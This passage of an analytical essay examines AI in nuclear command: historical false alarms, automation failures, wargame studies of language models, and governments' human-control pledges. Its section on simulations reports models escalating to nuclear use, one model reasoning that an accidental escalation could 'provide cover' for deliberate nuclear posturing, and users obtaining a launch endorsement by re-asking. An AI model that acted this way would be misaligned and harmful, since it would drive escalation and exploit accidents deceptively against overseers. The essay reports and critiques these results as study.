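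When the adviser was an algorithm, the predicted chance of changing an answer varied with how much people knew about AI. It was 20 percent for those with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate by only a small amount, less than two percentage points.

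These rates cover both good and bad advice, so they measure how much people relied on the adviser, which isn't always a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and people that unsure have good reason to listen to an adviser.

The drop in deference at the top of the scale fits Petrov, who knew his equipment well and doubted it. But the scale measured general knowledge of AI, such as whether people had written code, used AI products or heard about AI in the news. Petrov knew the faults of one machine, which probably helps more. An officer who has taken a short course on a warning system might be closer to the middle of the scale, where people deferred most.

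Horowitz and Kahn defend surveying the general public by arguing that relatively junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and that there is no reason to expect them to perform differently. I find this only partly convincing. Soldiers practise on their equipment for months and work with others who can question them. They also answer to superiors who may ask why they ignored the computer, which survey respondents didn't have to worry about.

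### Whether AI could catch a false alarm

Two of the false alarms offer an argument for using AI, because a program that could quickly compare many kinds of evidence might have explained them while they were happening. In September 1983 it could have calculated that the satellite, the clouds over Montana and the Sun were nearly in line, which Forden and colleagues published only in 2000. In January 1995 it could have matched the radar track to the letter Norway had sent five weeks earlier. An officer who received that letter in the first minute would have had a much easier decision.

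Both examples rely on hindsight. Oko's designers knew about sunlight and thought they had dealt with it, so they might have left the same gap in a more sophisticated program.

Combining the sensors' data in one program also weakens the cross-check between satellites and radars. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that two independent sensors together give a false alarm one day in 10,000. If the program that combines their data produces a false alarm of its own one day in 1,000, the total rises to about 11 days in 10,000. The program might still be useful for catching errors, but the officer would need to see each sensor's own readings on a display the program can't alter.

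Podvig makes his objection in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* by imagining SAC's random numbers replaced by an assessment screen from a sophisticated AI system. SAC could telephone NORAD, but the call might not settle anything if NORAD didn't know how the program had produced the screen. A program trained to produce plausible assessments might also make a mistake that looks much more like an attack than the random numbers did.

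He also points out that NORAD's line check had itself added a new way for the system to fail. A program that watches for false data would be one more component that could fail, and an enemy could try to deceive it.

But Podvig doesn't treat AI as a special danger. Computers have long processed the information that reaches people with nuclear responsibilities, and he thinks AI may differ only in degree. The 1980 alarms support him, since officers whose sensors showed nothing rejected numbers that NORAD couldn't explain. So an unexplained assessment is most dangerous when officers have nothing else to look at. I would worry less about whether anyone can explain the program's assessments than about whether a commander who has bought it decides the old displays are no longer worth the money.

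### Patriot missiles and a five-second pause

Some automated systems leave people very little time to examine the evidence. The American Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can fire interceptors automatically or with a crew's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

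The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's electronic identification had not worked. The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited their information about other aircraft, and they had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 after the system mistook it for a ballistic missile.

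The crew that fired on the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, so in that narrow sense a person was in control. But they had little time, no good second source of information and no training in how this machine made mistakes. Waiting was also dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been aimed at them. Giving the same crew a stronger right to refuse would have changed little.

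In the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, a fast system stopped without anyone having to decide to stop it. According to the American market regulators' joint report, a large investor had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index. The program sold faster as trading volume rose, whatever the price. Other automated traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell even faster. The price fell by more than 5 percent in about four and a half minutes.

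At 2:45 p.m. in New York, the Chicago exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. The exchange had decided long before which price movements would trigger a halt, and nobody worked out during those five seconds that the fall had gone too far.

The halt covered only that contract. Individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several minutes, some for a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Nobody can cancel a missile launch, so a nuclear system would need the halt to work everywhere the first time.

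An automatic pause is easy to accept when waiting does little harm. Five seconds makes little difference to a market but could kill a Patriot crew. For nuclear forces, the danger of waiting depends largely on the launch posture. A deep second strike, in which a country retaliates only after absorbing an attack, has something like the exchange's halt built in. Under launch on warning, every minute spent checking leaves less time to launch before the missiles arrive. This fits Podvig's view that the design of the command system, and the assumptions behind it, matter more than whether the technology is old-fashioned or uses AI.

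When a system acts in seconds, most of the useful refusals have to come before the alarm. An engineer can refuse to let it fire on one sensor's data alone, and a commander can leave it in a mode that requires approval. They have days to think, but they have to imagine the false alarm in advance.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested the machines that might advise officials, as well as the people they would advise. Most of this work uses large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which could summarise intelligence or draft options. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues let models make decisions for invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable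 pattern, and that in rare cases the games ended in nuclear use. It also describes an early comparison in which Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US-China crisis.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led one of two rival nuclear powers in 21 crises, which lasted 329 turns in all. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

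| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from few games. Each model appeared 14 times if its game against a copy of itself counts twice, so GPT-5.2's 14 percent represents two games. In both, it chose something less than all-out war, and a random accident built into the simulation escalated that choice to all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in its one case, on the fourth turn.

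GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game with a deadline, its private reasoning included the warning that "time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations", but it still chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the last turn. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

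No model in the tournament ever chose any of the eight options for conceding, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest move any model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of actions. When models eased off, they only reduced their use of violence.

The accidents are the part of Payne's game closest to a false alarm. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one, and only the model that had made the move was told it was unintended. Accidental escalation occurred in 86 percent of the games. An opponent that could not tell an accident from an attack was in roughly Savitsky's position during the American explosions. The side whose move had been changed did not always try to de-escalate. Claude's reasoning after one accident included the idea that the mistake might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear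 posturing.

Jensen and colleagues asked simpler questions many more times. Experts wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers put about 9,500 versions of these scenarios to each of eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, each model took the role of adviser to a real nuclear-armed country and chose one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

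Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers choosing either a threat or use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Averaged across the models, that share was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and about 10 percent when they advised the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

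The two studies seem to disagree about how readily models use nuclear weapons, partly because Payne counts whole games, which averaged about 16 turns, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. A model with a 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each of 16 independent turns would use nuclear weapons in about 28 percent of games. That is still far below the 64 to 86 percent that Payne found, so the setting must matter too. Payne's models were trying to win against an opponent that was also escalating, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation, with no reply from the enemy.

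A simulated game can show that a model's behaviour changes with a deadline, a country's name or a second attempt. This is useful to know before anyone relies on the model, because it may be cautious in one test and not in another. The game can't show how likely the same model would be to recommend a strike in a real command post, where it would have different instructions, documents and tools, and officers could argue with it. Some of Payne's most vivid material also echoes his script. Models described one leader's unpredictability as a strategic asset after their briefing had called that leader unpredictable. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so their results can't show whether experts would have been more restrained.

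### Whether an AI system could refuse

Language models can decline to answer on ethical grounds, but the models that Jensen and colleagues tested almost never did. Even GLM-4.7, which had the most missing answers, explicitly refused only 5 times in about 47,600 responses. The others nearly always picked an option, including when asked whether to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

Choosing not to escalate is a more useful kind of refusal, and models did it often. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose no escalation in 58 percent of its answers on escalation, more than any other model, but it also had the highest rate of choosing nuclear use, at 1.9 percent. An officer who usually advised restraint but occasionally recommended a nuclear strike would soon be removed from his post.

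Giving the models a way to opt out affected them somewhat as it had affected Weiner's participants. When the researchers repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Across all topics, the models proposed 40 alternatives, only one of which included a nuclear element. Many combined listed options or attached conditions to them, which made them closer to amendments than refusals.

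Neither study tested whether a model would check a doubtful signal and report it as false, as the warning officers did. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could not ask for more information in the multiple-choice test. In Payne's game, the other side's moves really happened, even if by accident. A better test would resemble the mixed exercises suggested earlier for officers and give the model a telephone and some sensors that report nothing.

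A deeper problem is that the answers are unstable. When only the order of the options changed, all five answers to the same question matched on just 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. In an earlier study, Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. If four command posts used the same model, they might get different answers by chance, but a flaw in its training could mislead all four, so they would lack the protection of four officers judging independently.

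A person who wants a different answer can also keep asking a model. Suppose a model refuses to endorse a launch 80 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent. Someone who asks it five times has about a 67 percent chance of getting at least one endorsement, and could also reword the request or switch to another model. A superior could have pressed Petrov to change his report, but Petrov would have remembered his first report. Designers would have to stop users from trying again to make a model's refusal hold, which would make a mistaken refusal equally hard to overturn.

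## Keeping a human veto: official promises and the objection from credibility

Governments have mostly responded to the prospect of AI in nuclear command by promising that people will stay in control. All five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers have made this promise in some form. Many of the promises concern the decision to launch, but the officers of 1979, 1980 and 1983 dismissed false warnings before any leader faced that decision. Some strategists also see a human veto as a weakness, because an enemy may not fear a threat that somebody could decline to carry out.

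### The promises from 2022 to 2025

In June 2022 Britain promised in its defence AI strategy to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times", whatever use it made of AI. That August the United States, Britain and France jointly promised, in a paper for the NPT review conference, to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In October the United States promised in its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, to keep a human "in the loop" for the same kinds of action. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes these texts and most of the later ones.

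Since 2012, the Pentagon has defined a weapon as having a human "in the loop" if an operator must select and authorise each target. A person "on the loop" can only interrupt a weapon that would otherwise act by itself.

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Congress put a different version into the American defence act for fiscal year 2025. Under Section 1638, AI should not weaken the rule that carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions".

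Russia has been more guarded. In December 2024 it told the UN that it considered human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't define them. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia said that human judgement plays a decisive role in nuclear matters, under strict oversight by the country's top leaders. That wording is broad enough to allow for Perimeter, which has a small crew in a bunker.

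The UN General Assembly first took up the subject on 1 December 2025. Its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urges nuclear powers to publish policies under which those systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The dangers it lists include less time to respond, misleading outputs and automation bias.

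The vote on the resolution was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to a United Nations press release. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

Three of the opponents had made a similar promise in 2022, so they may have objected less to the principle than to the UN setting the rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation complained that another resolution, on military AI in general, could lead to "a global governance regime" for the technology. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the NPT conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases". The conference ended that month without consensus, as Jiji Press'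 *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes.

### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) don't mention nuclear weapons. In its account of the summit, China added that AI "must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, thinks this wording echoes the 2024 statement, but notes that the new arrangements include no enforcement or verification.

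Before the summit, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had proposed something more specific. According to the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, he wanted to bar AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wanted both countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they couldn't use the same words to justify different amounts of automation.

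The incident channel could still matter in a nuclear false alarm. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. A government whose software had broken into the other side's warning system could then explain that it wasn't attacking. The other side would have to decide whether to believe it, since a real attacker might say the same thing.

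By November the talks had moved closer to the question of a human veto. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of AI (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The full text of the declaration, which the Greek site Newsbomb published in *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), does not mention AI.

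The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That would presumably include a nuclear launch. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024.

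In early December, at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 75 states called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under full human control. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports that all the nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### What the promises would have changed

On 6 June 1980 the human in the loop at the Strategic Air Command alerted the bombers because his instructions required it. A promise to keep people involved doesn't help much if their instructions don't allow for doubt.

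The promises also apply to different stages. The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The sentence in the American defence act covers what happens after the President has decided. The 2022 promise covers more, because "informing" a decision should include judging whether a warning is real.

Suppose that in November 1979 a single program had combined the satellite and radar data, mistaken the test for an attack, and reported 1,400 missiles to President Carter with high confidence. If Carter had then ordered a launch, a human would have controlled the decision, as the 2024 statement requires. The 2022 promise also requires human involvement in the warning, but an officer who simply forwarded the program's report might have satisfied it.

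A leader who makes a decision personally can also rely on a biased assessment. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the program's operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression.

None of the promises guarantees an officer a minimum time to check a warning, a view of the original sensor data, or protection if he reports a doubt. The Arms Control Association found that the major nuclear powers had no agreed definitions and were not discussing how to put the principle into practice. Governments could make more specific promises without revealing many secrets. For example, they could promise that officers will always be able to see each sensor's readings separately from the program's assessment.

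### The argument for removing the person

Nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying one out against another nuclear power would probably be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

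Leaders can make backing down harder by threatening in public, putting missiles on high alert, or letting lower-ranking officers launch. But in each case a person still has to choose to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated system could make a threat more believable because a computer doesn't take the consequences into account unless someone programs it to. They consider such systems very dangerous and don't recommend them, but they worry that some leaders will be tempted.

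A few strategists want automation for a different reason. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response because newer weapons could destroy its command system before anyone had time to order retaliation. They worried that leaders would be unable to respond, rather than unwilling.

### Testing automated threats on voters and politicians

Schwartz and Horowitz tested their argument in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but didn't mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning.

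The researchers varied whether Putin kept control over the threatened launch or an AI system would launch automatically when Russian early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Members of the public read one version, chosen at random, while Members of Parliament read both in random order. In the first experiment, the researchers also stated explicitly that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the later two experiments to make the test harder.

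The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the one that Putin controlled.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Opposition to crossing the line | Higher | No significant difference | Slightly higher (0.18 on a 7-point scale) |
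| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The evidence for automation is weakest among the MPs, who would have the most influence on a real decision. They didn't think the machine was more likely to fire, but they were somewhat less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

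Simply mentioning nuclear weapons had a larger effect on the public. In the first experiment, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 to 56 percent when Putin made an explicit threat of either kind.

The first experiment also gives reason to doubt that automation would help the country making the threat. A threat works by making defiance more dangerous than compliance. Participants thought automation raised the chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line, but also by about 13 points if it didn't. By their own estimates, automation did not make complying a better way to avoid a nuclear strike. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident might still encourage the target to back down, and the participants did become more opposed to crossing the line.

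The scenario also made the threat unusually easy to believe, because British and American intelligence confirmed that the system was switched on. A real leader would have to convince an enemy that it was on, and perhaps also that nobody could switch it off. A government that had promised human control would have to break that promise publicly to gain this advantage, because the system can't frighten an enemy who doesn't know about it.

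### A payoff example

A person who stops a launch after a false alarm also protects his own country, because the other side would probably retaliate. Whether this protection outweighs the weaker deterrent that comes with a human veto depends on how the enemy judges the risk of retaliation and how often false alarms occur.

Suppose an enemy gains 10 if it attacks and nobody retaliates, loses 90 if somebody does, and gets 0 if it doesn't attack. If q is the chance of retaliation, its expected payoff from attacking is:

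10 × (1 − q) − 90 × q = 10 − 100q

Attacking is worthwhile only if q, the probability of retaliation, is below 10 percent. A machine that always retaliates would give the enemy a payoff of −90. A person who retaliates half the time would give it −40, which is still enough to deter an attack. The machine adds useful deterrence only if the enemy thinks the person would decline to retaliate more than nine times in ten. That is hard to assume about leaders whose cities have just been destroyed, but easier to believe about a leader who has threatened nuclear war to protect a limited conquest.

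Now consider the country making the threat, and suppose that a mistaken launch would cost it 100. It should keep the person if:

f × v × 100 > d × L

Here f is the yearly chance of a false alarm that would set off the machine, and v is the share of those alarms that the person would stop. The person's presence may also encourage the enemy to attack. The yearly chance of attack that this adds is d, and L is the loss if an attack happens.

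| Situation | f | v | d | L | Benefit of the person | Cost of the person | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy fears either one | 1% | 90% | 0% | 100 | 0.9 | 0 | Person |
| The enemy expects the person to decline | 1% | 90% | 2% | 100 | 0.9 | 2 | Machine |
| The same enemy, with less at stake | 1% | 90% | 2% | 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Person |
| The same enemy, with more false alarms | 5% | 90% | 2% | 100 | 4.5 | 2 | Person |
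| The person nearly always follows the computer | 1% | 5% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Machine |

The credibility objection outweighs the case for a human veto in the second row, where false alarms are rare and the enemy expects the person to refuse to retaliate even though the country could lose as much as in a nuclear war. These conditions are unlikely to occur together, because people are most likely to retaliate when they have lost the most.

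The last row is more worrying because it could describe a country that has kept its promise. A person approves each launch but rarely questions the computer, so he provides almost no protection against false alarms. If keeping him weakens the country's threat even slightly, that does more harm than he prevents. The government would do better to give him the time and information to catch more errors than to remove him.

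The false-alarm rate depends heavily on what triggers the machine. A machine that acted on NORAD's outgoing messages in June 1980 would have fired twice in four days. One that waited for nuclear explosions would make far fewer mistakes, but people could wait for explosions too, so removing people from the decision would help only if the attack killed everyone who could order retaliation. The system in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario would be much more dangerous than a machine that waited for explosions, because it would launch a nuclear weapon if a sensor mistook something harmless for a NATO aircraft.

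The objection also applies more to some refusals than to others. A leader who would believe a warning and still decline to retaliate might encourage an enemy. An enemy learns much less from an officer who dismisses a false alarm, because that officer might well report a real attack. A country can therefore give its warning officers wide freedom to doubt alarms without giving up its threat to retaliate. An enemy could still try to exploit that freedom by disguising a small first strike as a computer fault, but it would also have to fool the other sensors, and any surviving weapons could still be used against it.
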